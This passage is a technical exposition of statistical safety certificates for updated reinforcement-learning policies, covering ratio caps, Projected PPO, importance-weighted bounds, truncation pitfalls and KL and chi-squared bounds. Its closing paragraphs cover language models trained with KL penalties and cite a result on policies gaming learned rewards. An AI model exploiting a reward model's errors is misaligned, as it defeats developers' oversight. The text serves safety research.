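A developer who already has a fast but unsafe policy, perhaps from a simulator, can project it. SPoRt also includes a method for training the new policy under the cap, which is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a widely used algorithm that runs a policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It limits each update by clipping, which means that once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction since the last update, typically 20 per cent, changing it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective.

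Clipping alone cannot replace the cap. It removes the incentive for large ratios but does not prevent them, and it compares each policy only with the previous one. Two successive updates with a ratio of 1.12 each can produce a ratio of 1.25 to the original policy. With the figures from the table, the bound would rise from 0.009 to 0.10 after the first update and exceed 1 after the second.

Projected PPO starts with the task policy equal to the base policy and repeats these steps:

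1. Run the projected policy in the environment and store the probabilities it gave to its actions.
2. Estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
3. Update the task policy, clipping its ratio to the projected policy that produced the data.
4. Update the estimates of future reward.

In step 3, the algorithm compares the task policy with the projected policy, which keeps the task policy from drifting far from what the robot is allowed to do. Ordinary PPO would compare the task policy with its own earlier version. Before the first update, the algorithm also learns to predict the base policy's rewards, because poor predictions would lead to poor updates.

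Every policy that the robot follows during training satisfies the cap, so the bound covers this training too. Cloete and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, or roughly 2,000 episodes. A bound of 0.1 per episode would still allow about 200 violations over that period. The bound doesn't cover the earlier training of the base policy, which caused several violations in their simulator. For a real robot, Cloete and colleagues suggest training the base policy in a simulator or with a safety harness.

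### The reach-avoid experiment

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on the simulated robot that has to reach a goal and avoid a hazard. The new policies had to reach the goal faster, which encourages paths that pass close to the hazard.

To keep T small, they had the robot make decisions a tenth as often as usual. They also cut the episode limit from the 100 steps used in training the base policy to 21, because the trained policy needed only about 14 on average. A run that hasn't reached the goal within 21 steps counts as a violation. The base bound of 0.009, from about 10,000 runs at δ = 10⁻⁷, applies to this limit.

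Cloete and colleagues chose the limit of 21 using the same runs. They calculated a separate base bound for each limit up to 100 and picked the limit that allowed the largest cap before the bound reached 1. Because they chose among about 100 certificates, the chance of error could be as high as 100 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵. That is still negligible, but with δ = 0.05 the same procedure would have needed a correction.

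The experiments compared two ways of getting a faster policy, SPoRt and Projected PPO. SPoRt used a pre-trained policy that had learned to drive straight at the goal, ignoring the hazard, and projected it only at test time. Projected PPO trained a separate policy for each value of the cap. The table compares the prior bound from the formula with the measured bound from 1,000 test episodes at each setting.

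| Cap c | Prior bound | Measured bound, pre-trained policy | Measured bound, Projected PPO | Average steps to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.009 | About 0.025 | About 0.025 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | About 0.025 | About 0.025 | About 13.7 |
| 1.25 | About 1 | About 0.025 | About 0.025 | Not stated |
| 100 | Vacuous | Much higher | About 0.025 | 11.3 (pre-trained), 12.0 (Projected PPO) |

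At c = 1.12, the robot reached the goal about 2 per cent sooner, but the prior bound rose elevenfold. The measured bounds hardly moved, so the true risk probably rose much less than the formula allows for. The measured bounds are coarse, though. If they use the same δ of 10⁻⁷, a test of 1,000 episodes with no violations gives a bound of 1 − 10^(−7/1000) = 0.016, and a measured bound of 0.025 corresponds to only three or four violations. That is a rate of 0.3 or 0.4 per cent, close to the base policy's rate in the original 10,000 runs. The prior bound of 0.1 is at least 25 times that rate.

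For very small changes in policy, the formula gives the better bound. When the cap c is at most about 1.05, 0.009 × c^21 is below 0.025 because the base bound uses a larger sample.

Above c = 1.25, the theorem no longer gives a useful bound, and the results are purely empirical. At c = 100, the factor c^T is 10^42. The pre-trained policy had by then become the fastest, but its average path crossed the hazard and its violation rate had risen sharply. The Projected PPO policy was about 14 per cent faster than the base policy, and its measured bound was still around 0.025. Under the larger cap it had mainly become less random, and its average path still went around the hazard.

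Cloete and colleagues attribute this to training with the projection in place, so that the policy learns what works after projection. Other differences may have contributed. Projected PPO started from the safe base policy, and its training episodes ended, with no further reward, when it entered the hazard. The pre-trained policy could drive on through the hazard during its training. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the projection. In their talk, Cloete and colleagues suggest treating the cap as a setting for risk aversion until someone finds a tighter bound. A developer who does this with a cap of 5 or 100 is using a tuning method that worked in one simulated task and doesn't provide a safety certificate.

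### How large a cap the horizon allows

A developer would normally start from the highest acceptable violation probability, ε_max, and solve for the cap:

c = (ε_max/ε_base)^(1/T).

With ε_base = 0.009, the results are:

| Acceptable bound ε_max | Cap for T = 21 | Cap for T = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.039 | 1.0008 |
| 0.1 | 1.121 | 1.0024 |
| 1 (vacuous) | 1.251 | 1.0047 |

For 1,000 steps and a bound of 0.1, no action may become more than 0.24 per cent more likely, so an action with probability 0.5 could rise only to 0.5012. The mean of a Gaussian policy could move by about 0.0024 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in the robot's behaviour. Even in the reach-avoid task, a cap of 1.023 would make the bound vacuous if each episode had ten times as many decisions.

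More base runs raise the cap only slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of ε_base. For T = 1,000 and a bound of 0.1, reducing ε_base from 0.009 to 0.0009 raises the permitted increase from 0.24 to 0.47 per cent. That reduction requires roughly ten times as many runs and a base policy safe enough to meet the lower value.

In their talk, Cloete and colleagues give a more favourable example, with ε_base = 0.00017, ε_max = 0.01 and T = 10, which allows a cap of 1.5. Certifying that ε_base would take about 95,000 runs without a violation at δ = 10⁻⁷, or about 17,600 at δ = 0.05. A useful cap therefore requires short episodes, a very safe base policy and enough test runs to certify its violation rate. Some long tasks allow ways round the exponent T, but these need further assumptions.

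### Certifying each new policy afresh

The tester can instead discard the old bound and test each new policy from scratch, by fixing the policy, collecting new runs and applying the binomial formula. This works however much the policy has changed, and T doesn't appear in the resulting bound.

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) follows this approach with a different statistical tool. It runs a finished policy for several episodes without further training and uses them to calculate a bound on the policy's performance. The bounds were tighter for more expert policies, much as the binomial bound is lower for safer ones. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) considers a policy that is still learning and seeks a separate bound on the violation probability at a given training time step.

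A developer can use such certificates to decide whether to deploy a policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this for certificates that bound how far the current policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The developer deploys the policy if the bound is below a tolerance, and otherwise collects more data. These certificates don't bound safety violations, since a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward and still break a rule that the reward ignores. The same procedure would work just as well with a bound on violations.

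The main drawback is still that every new policy has to run before it is certified, which risks accidents. If a policy fails in every episode, the tester can stop after the first few accidents, but a policy that fails once in 100 episodes is harder to detect.

Repeated testing also uses up δ. If a developer certifies ten successive policies at δ = 0.05 each, the chance that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 40 per cent. To keep the total at 0.05 over 100 policies, the tester can give each a δ of 0.0005, which raises the minimum number of clean runs for a bound of 0.003 from 998 to 2,530 per policy. If the number of updates is unknown, the tester can give the j-th policy a share of δ/(j(j + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, and the hundredth policy then needs about 4,070 clean runs. In this example the correction makes each test at most about four times as long,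 so most of the extra runs come from testing 100 policies.

The approval standard also matters. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies a regulator that must approve or reject a series of software updates. If each update only needs to be not much worse than its predecessor, quality can decline gradually, which is called bio-creep in drug trials. This happened frequently under simple approval rules in the paper's simulations. If a robot's violation rate may rise by 10 per cent with each update, it could be nearly seven times the original rate after 20 updates. Holding every version to the same limit, such as 0.003, prevents this drift. The paper also proposes rules that control error rates over the whole sequence of updates, including the expected number of bad approvals. This is more lenient than requiring every certificate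 to be true at once, and may suit a product that is updated often.

The cap and the fresh test can also be combined. The cap limits the risk during the new policy's first episodes, and the test then replaces the loose prior bound with a measured one. In the reach-avoid task at c = 1.12, the developer would have a guarantee of only 0.1 for the first 1,000 episodes and about 0.025 afterwards. With 10,000 episodes and a similar failure rate, the bound would return to about 0.009, and the developer could use the new policy as the base for another round.

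Each round would require another 10,000 episodes, and the first increased speed by about 2 per cent. The policy can also change less with each round, because a Gaussian policy has to become narrower every time. If one component of the action moves as far as the cap of 1.12 allows in each round, its standard deviation falls to about 64 per cent of the original after eight rounds, and the largest permitted shift falls with it.

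## Reweighting recorded trajectories

Multiplying the old bound by the largest importance ratio treats every violation as if it had that ratio. The tester can instead use the recordings to calculate each trajectory's actual ratio w(τ), weight the trajectory by it, average the weighted violations, and put a confidence bound on the average. Researchers call this high-confidence off-policy evaluation because it evaluates one policy using runs of another.

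Suppose that under the new routing rule, the robot takes the shortcut through the yard in 3 episodes out of 100 instead of 1, and uses a back gate in 2 out of 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. No lorry ever comes near the back gate, but the tester doesn't know that. The largest ratio is 20, for the gate, so the multiplied bound is 20 times the old one. But all the violations happen in the yard, where the ratio is 3, so the violation probability only triples, from 0.001 to 0.003. The tester can estimate this smaller increase by weighting the recordings.

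### Three weighted averages

Let zᵢ be 1 if the recorded trajectory τᵢ contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary importance-sampling estimator is

v̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(τᵢ) zᵢ.

If 100,000 recorded runs contain 100 violations, all in the yard, each violation counts as 3 and the estimate is 300/100,000 = 0.003. If the base policy covers the new one, this estimator is unbiased, because its average over possible samples equals v_new by the change-of-measure identity. A single estimate can still be far from v_new and can even exceed 1.

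The per-decision estimator weights the reward or penalty at each step only by the product of the action ratios up to that step. For a safety property, the penalty is 1 at the step where the violation happens. Later actions can't undo the violation, and their ratios average to 1, so leaving them out removes noise and keeps the estimator unbiased. If the robot comes too close to a lorry at step 5 and then takes 15 more actions with a ratio of 1.2 each, the ordinary estimator counts that violation about 15 times as heavily as the per-decision one. The per-decision estimator doesn't help with a rule like "reach the goal in time", because a violation is certain only at the end.

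The self-normalised estimator divides by the total weight instead of by N:

v̂ = Σ w(τᵢ) zᵢ / Σ w(τᵢ).

The weighted importance sampling estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and usually varies less, but it is biased. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) describe the bias in *Bootstrapping with Models*. With a single trajectory the weight cancels, so the estimator estimates the base policy's value, and it moves towards the new policy's value only as the sample grows. If the new policy is more dangerous than the base policy, a small sample will make it look too safe. The bias does less harm when the only question is whether the new policy is better than the old one, because a bias towards the old value can't make a worse policy look better than the old one.

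### Effective sample size

A few heavily weighted trajectories can dominate any of these averages. The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs of the new policy itself that would give an equally precise estimate. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, define it as

ESS = N / E[w²],

where E[w²] is the average squared weight under the base policy, also called the second moment. The weights average 1, so their variance is E[w²] − 1. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the variance of the ordinary estimator is at most E[w²]/N, or 1/ESS.

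If the new robot takes the shortcut through the yard in 3 episodes out of 100 instead of 1, and otherwise behaves the same, E[w²] is 0.01 × 3² + 0.99 × 0.98², or about 1.04. The effective sample size of 1,000 recorded runs is then about 960. If the new robot always takes the shortcut, the weight is 100 for runs through the yard and 0 for the rest, so E[w²] is 100 and the effective sample size falls to 10, which is about the number of recorded runs that went through the yard.

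In practice, testers usually estimate the effective sample size as (Σ w)² / Σ w², which reflects only the weights that appeared in the sample.

### Confidence bounds on the average

The binomial formula needs outcomes that are 0 or 1, and a weighted violation can be 3 or 20. The usual alternative is a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives

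v_new ≤ v̂ + b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where b is the largest value that a weighted violation can take. A tester who doesn't know which trajectories can contain a violation has to set b to the largest ratio. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance V:

v_new ≤ v̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)).

Here b is divided by N, and in Hoeffding's inequality only by √N, so a large ratio does less damage once there are many runs. For the robot with the back gate, with b = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

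| Method | 1,000 runs, no violations | 100,000 runs, 100 violations in the yard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binomial bound times the largest ratio | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| Hoeffding | 0.77 | 0.080 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.17 | 0.0055 |

The true value is 0.003. With 1,000 clean runs, multiplying the old bound gives a tighter result than reweighting, because the binomial formula is efficient for rare failures. With 100,000 runs, empirical Bernstein gives a bound less than a quarter as large. Hoeffding's inequality gives the loosest bound of the three in both columns.

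Both inequalities fail if b is infinite, as it is for a Gaussian policy that becomes more random. Metelli and colleagues therefore use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a finite second moment. They state the result as a lower bound on reward, but it holds for any bounded quantity. For violations it becomes

v_new ≤ v̂ + √((1 − δ) E[w²] / (δN)).

This bound allows a Gaussian policy to become more random, as long as its variance stays below twice the base policy's. The disadvantage is that δ appears in the denominator rather than inside a logarithm. For 1,000 runs and E[w²] = 1.04, the margin is 0.14 at δ = 0.05 and about 100 at the δ of 10⁻⁷ that Cloete and colleagues used.

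The second moment is also hard to calculate over a whole episode, because it depends on which states the robot reaches, and therefore on the environment. For a single decision in a known situation, the developer can calculate it from the two policies. Metelli and colleagues mainly use their bound to train policies. They combine its constants into one adjustable number and look for the policy with the best lower bound. This discourages large departures from the base policy, but a bound with an adjusted constant is no longer a certificate.

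Some finite-sample methods for single decisions don't require the largest weight to be known or even finite, though the base policy must still cover the new one. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, derive such methods for problems in which an agent sees some information, takes one action and receives a reward. In one example, a trial gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are then 5 while the largest is 1,000, so an interval based on the observed variance can be much narrower than one based on the largest weight. These intervals also stay valid if the tester keeps adding data until the result is clear, a practice that would invalidate the binomial bound.

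### Cutting off the largest weights

For long episodes, the weights that could occur are often far larger than any that do occur. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, made use of this gap. They wanted a lower bound on a new policy's expected return, the total reward of an episode, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write X for a recorded return multiplied by its weight. They replace X by Y = min(X, M), where M is a cut-off fixed in advance. This can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the average of Y is also a lower bound on the average of X. Since no Y exceeds M, the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with M in place of b:

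expected return ≥ average of Y − √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) − 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is now the sample variance of Y. A high cut-off leaves a large last term, and a low one discards too much of the reward. Thomas and colleagues choose M with one twentieth of the trajectories and calculate the bound from the rest, because a cut-off fitted to the same data would invalidate the inequality. Their full theorem lets each trajectory have its own cut-off and allows recordings from several base policies.

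They first tested the bound on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The episodes had 20 steps and the data set contained 100,000 trajectories. The largest weighted return that could have occurred was over a billion, while the largest observed was about 316. The average was 0.191, and the best cut-off was about 100. The 95 per cent lower bounds were:

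| Inequality | Lower bound on expected return |
| --- | --- |
| Truncated weights | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The return can't be negative, so the last two bounds are vacuous. Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of the observed values, and its lower bound depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one.

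The second test was an advertising problem with 20 decisions per visitor, in a simulator that the team trained on data from a large company's website. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. Most trajectories contained no click, so each carried little information. With 2 million trajectories from the existing policy, the truncated bound for the new one was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

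### Choosing a policy with the same recordings

A cap on the ratio lets the developer choose any policy under it after seeing the test results. Reweighting doesn't allow this, because each candidate has its own weights and its own chance of looking better in the sample than it really is. Metelli and colleagues point out that a search for the highest weighted return, with enough freedom, would put as much probability as possible on the best recorded outcome. A search for the lowest weighted violation rate is worse, because any policy that avoids all the recorded violations gets an estimate of zero, even if it does so by taking actions that nobody has recorded.

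Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, separate the search from the test. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for the policy that looks best among those likely to pass the test.
3. Calculate that one policy's lower bound from the test set. Release the policy if the bound reaches the required performance, and otherwise report that no solution was found.

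Because the test set is used for only one policy, the chance of releasing a policy that is worse than required is at most δ. Repeating the procedure k times with fresh test data raises this bound to kδ. The paper gives 2δ, which is right for two rounds. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues reuse the old test data in later rounds. The strict guarantee for this version holds only until the first change of policy, because later candidates depend partly on the data used to test them.

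They compared three ways of calculating the bound in step 3: the truncated inequality, Student's t-test and the bootstrap. The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a bell curve. The bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the recorded one and uses the spread of their averages. They call these last two methods "semi-safe" because each relies on a reasonable but false assumption. In mountain car, they found an improvement with 900 trajectories using the truncated inequality, or 400 when they limited how far the search could move from the original policy. With the bootstrap, they needed as few as 50.

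The approximate methods made few mistakes in these tests. None released a bad policy in a small grid world or in the advertising problem, and in mountain car the error rate was below 0.6 per cent, against the permitted 5 per cent. However, these tests all used lower bounds on reward, and the reason the methods did well doesn't apply to violations. Most weights are close to zero and a few are very large, so a sample that misses the large ones gives too low an average. This error is cautious when estimating reward, but dangerous when estimating violations because it makes the policy look safer than it is.

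### The direction of truncation

The same reversal occurs with truncation. Cutting large weights lowers the estimated reward and makes a lower bound on it more conservative. If the tester also cuts the weights of violating trajectories, the estimated violation probability falls too, and an upper bound calculated from it can be false. Truncation most reduces the weights of violations that have become much more likely under the new policy.

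The repair is to count safe trajectories instead. The new policy's probability of a safe trajectory is 1 − v_new, which is also the average of w(τ)(1 − z) over the base policy's trajectories. Cutting the weights at M can only reduce this average. The theorem of Thomas and colleagues then gives a number L that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is no higher than the probability of a safe trajectory. Subtracting from 1 gives

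v_new ≤ 1 − L.

The repaired bound still holds even if the base policy doesn't cover the new one. Trajectories that the base policy never produces are missing from the average, which lowers L and raises the bound. If the base robot never enters the yard and the new one always does, every recorded weight is 0, so L is at most 0 and the tester correctly gets a vacuous bound.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, had already published a similar correction for an advertising system. They set every weight above a limit to 0 instead of reducing it to the limit. Then they add the largest possible contribution of the discarded part. For a violation probability, the upper limit before allowing for sampling error is

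average of w̄z + (1 − average of w̄),

where w̄ is the clipped weight. The true weights average 1, so the term in brackets is the probability, under the new policy, of the trajectories that the clipping removed. The formula treats all of them as violations. It equals 1 minus the average of w̄(1 − z), so this is the same repair with a different way of cutting.

The repaired bound can be higher than bounds from other methods. Suppose the robot that only triples its use of the shortcut has 1,000 clean runs on record, ten of them through the yard. With M = 3 and δ = 0.05, the repaired bound is 0.043. Applying the empirical Bernstein inequality directly to the weighted violations, with b = 3, gives 0.026, and multiplying the binomial bound by 3 gives 0.009. The repaired bound is higher because the safe trajectories' weights vary from run to run, which counts as uncertainty even when no run fails.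 The repair is most useful when the largest ratio is too big for the other two methods.

In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) certify the average return of policies drawn at random from a distribution that their algorithm learns. They record new runs with the central policy of that distribution and use importance weights to evaluate the others. They write that clipping large weights introduces a bias that is "strictly pessimistic" and leaves the certificate valid. Their proof assumes that the return is never negative, and under that assumption clipping can only lower the estimated return.

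The same argument fails for a penalty. If a developer scores a safe episode 0 and a violation −1, clipping brings the average closer to 0, which makes the policy look better than it is. If the developer scores a safe episode 1 and a violation 0, clipping is pessimistic again, and the certificate becomes the repaired bound. The choice of scale therefore matters, even though both scales rank policies identically. Hanna and colleagues noticed a related effect when they bootstrapped weighted returns. In preliminary experiments, their lower bounds were overconfident until they rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. Every step in their mountain car task subtracts a point, so before rescaling, weights near zero pull the estimate towards a perfect score.

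In their implementation, Zitouni and colleagues use a form of self-normalised weights, which they describe as having the same conservative property. The proof requires every substitute weight to be no larger than the true ratio, but normalised weights can be larger. If the recorded ratios average 0.9, for example, dividing by that average raises every one of them. The theorem also assumes that the weighted rewards stay within the range of the unweighted ones, and clipping at a level above 1 doesn't ensure that. The certificates may still be correct in the four simulated robot tasks that they tested, but the clipping argument doesn't prove it.

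### A fatal action that the recordings miss

Suppose the base robot drives onto a loading ramp in 1 episode out of 100,000, where it always crashes. The new policy drives onto the ramp in 1 episode out of 10. Nothing else is dangerous, so the violation probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.1. A trajectory that ends in a crash has a weight of 10,000, and every other trajectory has a weight of about 0.9.

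A sample of 1,000 base runs contains no crash 99 per cent of the time, and the ordinary, per-decision and self-normalised estimates are then all 0. Nearly all the remaining samples contain one crash, which makes the ordinary estimate 10,000/1,000 = 10. The ordinary estimate averages 0.1 over all samples, so it is unbiased, but it is never close to 0.1 in any one sample.

The standard checks don't reveal the problem. In a sample without a crash, all the weights are equal, so the estimated effective sample size is 1,000. The true one is about 1, because E[w²] is about 1,001. The t-test adds a multiple of the sample standard deviation to the average, and both are 0. The bootstrap resamples 1,000 zeros, so it gets only zeros. Both methods therefore give an upper bound of 0, which is false in 99 per cent of samples, although they are supposed to err in only 5 per cent. The t-test relies on a large-sample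 approximation, and 1,000 runs are far too few for it here. The bootstrap assumes that the recorded sample represents the distribution, but this one contains no crash.

For a sample without a crash, δ = 0.05 and a cut-off of 1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Upper bound on the violation probability | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t-test or bootstrap on weighted violations | 0 | False |
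| Truncated violation weights | 0.009 | False |
| Cantelli, with the true second moment | 4.4 | Vacuous |
| Binomial bound times the largest ratio | 30 | Vacuous |
| Empirical Bernstein | 86 | Vacuous |
| Hoeffding | 387 | Vacuous |
| 1 minus the lower bound for safe trajectories | 0.109 | True and informative |

The valid methods use information beyond the recorded violations. Four of them use the largest ratio or the second moment, which the developer calculates from the policies. From either number, the developer can tell that a rare trajectory could have a very large effect. The repaired bound uses the fact that the weights must average 1. The recorded weights average 0.9, so trajectories with a combined probability of 0.1 under the new policy are missing from the sample, and the bound counts them all as violations. The remaining 0.009 allows for sampling error. Self-normalising would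 have hidden the missing probability by scaling the average back up to 1.

No valid method could do much better. As with a yard the base robot rarely visits, a sample without a crash looks the same whether the ramp is deadly or harmless. A valid bound must therefore nearly always be at least 0.1 for such a sample.

Recording more runs of the base policy helps slowly, because the tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one trip onto the ramp. Bottou and colleagues suggest splitting the uncertainty into the part that comes from the limited number of runs and the part that comes from the missing weight. If the first part is larger, the tester should collect more runs of the same policy. If the second is larger, as it is here, the tester should change the policy that collects the data so that it takes the unexplored actions more often.

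They did this on Microsoft's Bing search engine, for the thresholds that decide which advertisements appear prominently. They multiplied the thresholds by random factors, mostly between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. From these data they predicted what would happen with lower thresholds. The predictions closely matched the results from a separate group of pages on which they had lowered the thresholds by about 18 per cent. The uncertainty grew sharply for thresholds outside the range they had explored.

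An advertising system can explore unusual settings, though it will misplace some advertisements. The robot would crash if it explored the ramp, so the developer would have to test the ramp in a simulator, where the yard may differ from the real one.

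## Bounds from average distances between policies

Multiplying the old bound by the largest importance ratio makes the result depend on the most extreme trajectory, however unlikely it is. A divergence is a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Most divergences average over all trajectories, so a huge ratio may have little effect if it occurs in very few episodes. Several inequalities convert a divergence into an upper bound on the new policy's violation probability, again without running that policy.

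### From a divergence to a probability

Write p for the base policy's violation probability and q for the new policy's.

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of |P_new(τ) − P_base(τ)| over all trajectories. It equals the largest amount by which the two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. A violation is an event, so

q ≤ p + TV.

If the delivery robot takes the shortcut in 3 episodes out of 100 instead of 1, the total variation is 0.02 and the bound is 0.021. The bound allows for every additional trip through the yard to end in a violation.

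The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the importance ratio over the new policy's trajectories. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. To get a bound from it, sort all trajectories into two groups, violating and safe. This throws away detail, which can't increase the divergence, so the KL between the two-outcome distributions is at most the KL between the full ones:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

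A computer finds the largest q that satisfies this. For the robot, the KL is 0.013 nats and the bound is 0.0096.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of the importance ratio w under the base policy, or E[w²] − 1. Let z be 1 for a violating trajectory and 0 for a safe one. Because w averages 1 and z averages p, the change-of-measure identity gives q − p = E[(w − 1)(z − p)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

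q ≤ p + √(χ² p(1 − p)).

For the robot this gives 0.0074. Multiplying p by the largest ratio gives 0.003, which is exact in this case.

These measures are related. Metelli and colleagues describe the importance weights with the Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number α called the order:

D_α = ln(E[w^α]) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a bound for every order above 1:

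q ≤ p^(1 − 1/α) × (E[w^α])^(1/α).

At infinite order, the bound is p times the largest ratio. A higher order makes the bound shrink faster as p falls, but also makes it more sensitive to extreme ratios.

For small p, all these bounds increase with p, so the tester can replace p with the certified ε. As with the cap on the ratio, the resulting bound is false with probability at most δ, even if the developer chooses the new policy after seeing the test results.

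### Two actions, a hundred steps

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions per episode, each between two actions, A and B. The base policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. The new policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, whatever the state. The tester knows that the base policy's violation probability is 0.001, but not which sequences of actions lead to a violation.

The largest ratio is 1.2^100, or about 83 million, for the episode with 100 A's. Each step adds 0.0201 nats of KL, or 2.01 over the episode. E[w²] is 1.04 per step and 1.04^100 = 50.5 for the episode, so χ² is 49.5. The table also gives the bounds for a much less safe base policy, with p = 0.1.

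| Method | Bound for p = 0.001 | Bound for p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest ratio | Vacuous (83,000) | Vacuous |
| Total variation, estimated from KL | Vacuous (1.004) | Vacuous (1.10) |
| Total variation, exact (0.686) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| KL, inverted | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Chi-squared | 0.22 | Vacuous (2.2) |
| Best possible | 0.136 | 0.77 |

The second row uses Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which is convenient because KL is easy to add up over steps. The inequality becomes useless once the KL reaches 2 nats. The exact total variation comes from the event that the episode contains at least 56 A's, which has probability 0.136 under the base policy and 0.821 under the new one. An event this common under the base policy can't be the violation if p is 0.001, but the total variation bound doesn't use that information. This omission matters less for p = 0.1, where total variation gives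 the tightest of the general bounds.

Other Rényi orders don't help much. For p = 0.001, the best order is about 1.9, which also gives a bound of 0.22. Order 3 gives 0.44, and the bound at order 4 is vacuous.

The per-step figures combine exactly in this example because the policies ignore the state. When policies depend on the state, as they usually do, the KL of an episode is the sum of the per-step KLs, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Nobody has recorded those states, but the developer can still bound the episode's KL by limiting the per-step KL in every state and multiplying that limit by T.

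Total variation is more convenient in this respect. If the new policy replaces the base policy one step at a time, starting with the last step, each replacement changes the trajectory distribution by at most the total variation between the two policies at that step, averaged over the states that the base policy reaches. The sum of these averages bounds the total variation of the episode from above, and the tester can estimate this sum from the recordings.

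The reversed KL divergence, which averages over the base policy's trajectories, also needs only recorded states. It is 2.04 nats in the example, almost the same as before, but inverting it gives a bound of 0.87 instead of 0.39. A trajectory that the base policy rarely produces contributes little to this average, even if the new policy produces it often.

### The best possible bound

The bottom row of the table comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which concerns tests that decide which of two distributions produced an observation. Among tests that raise a false alarm under the first distribution with probability at most p, the lemma identifies the one that detects the second distribution most often. That test raises the alarm for the observations with the largest ratios, up to a total false-alarm probability of p.

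A violation corresponds to the alarm. The base policy violates with probability p, and in the worst case the violating trajectories are those with the largest importance ratios. In the example, these are all episodes with 66 or more A's and about an eighth of those with exactly 65. Together they have probability 0.001 under the base policy and 0.136 under the new one. An environment could make exactly these episodes end in a violation, so no bound that uses only p and the two trajectory distributions can go below 0.136.

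The same result has a simple form in terms of weights:

q ≤ p × (average weight of the share p of base trajectories with the largest weights).

In the example, that average is 136. The largest weight, 83 million, hardly affects it, because the base policy produces 100 A's in a row with probability 2^(−100).

For a real robot, the distribution of the weights depends on the states the robot reaches. The tester can estimate this distribution from recordings, but this is hard when p is small. With p = 0.003 and 1,000 runs, the average uses only the three largest recorded weights. In the example of the deadly ramp, those three would almost certainly come from ordinary trips. The divergences have the same weakness if the tester estimates them from recordings instead of calculating them from the policies.

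### A small KL and a rare failure

Suppose the base policy fails once in a million episodes and the new policy has a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats from it. Inverting the two-outcome KL bounds the new policy's failure rate at about 1.2 per cent, which is 12,000 times the base rate. A policy reaches this bound if it makes every failing trajectory 12,000 times as likely and every other trajectory 1.2 per cent less likely.

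The KL stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The failing trajectories have a log-ratio of about 9.4 and a new probability of 0.012, so they contribute only 0.11 to the KL. Making the base policy safer helps little. If it fails once in a billion episodes, a new policy with the same KL can still fail in 0.7 per cent of episodes.

A chi-squared divergence of 0.1 is a stricter limit. It implies a KL of at most ln 1.1, or 0.095 nats. For an old rate of p = 10⁻⁶, it bounds the new rate at 0.0003, still about 300 times as high. A cap of 1.1 on the ratio of every whole trajectory would limit the rise in the rate to 10 per cent.

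This matters for language models because developers often train them to score well on a learned reward, with a KL penalty that grows as the model's distribution over responses moves away from the original model's. Here a trajectory is a complete response. If the original model gives a dangerous response once in a million times, a new model can give one every time with a KL of 13.8 nats from the original, because ln(10⁶) = 13.8. Over a 500-token response, that averages less than 0.03 nats per token.

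*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about rewards. If the learned reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore, then some policies achieve an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL while being no more useful than the original model. A KL penalty therefore permits this failure, but the paper did not find it in the reward models it examined, which appeared to have light tails.

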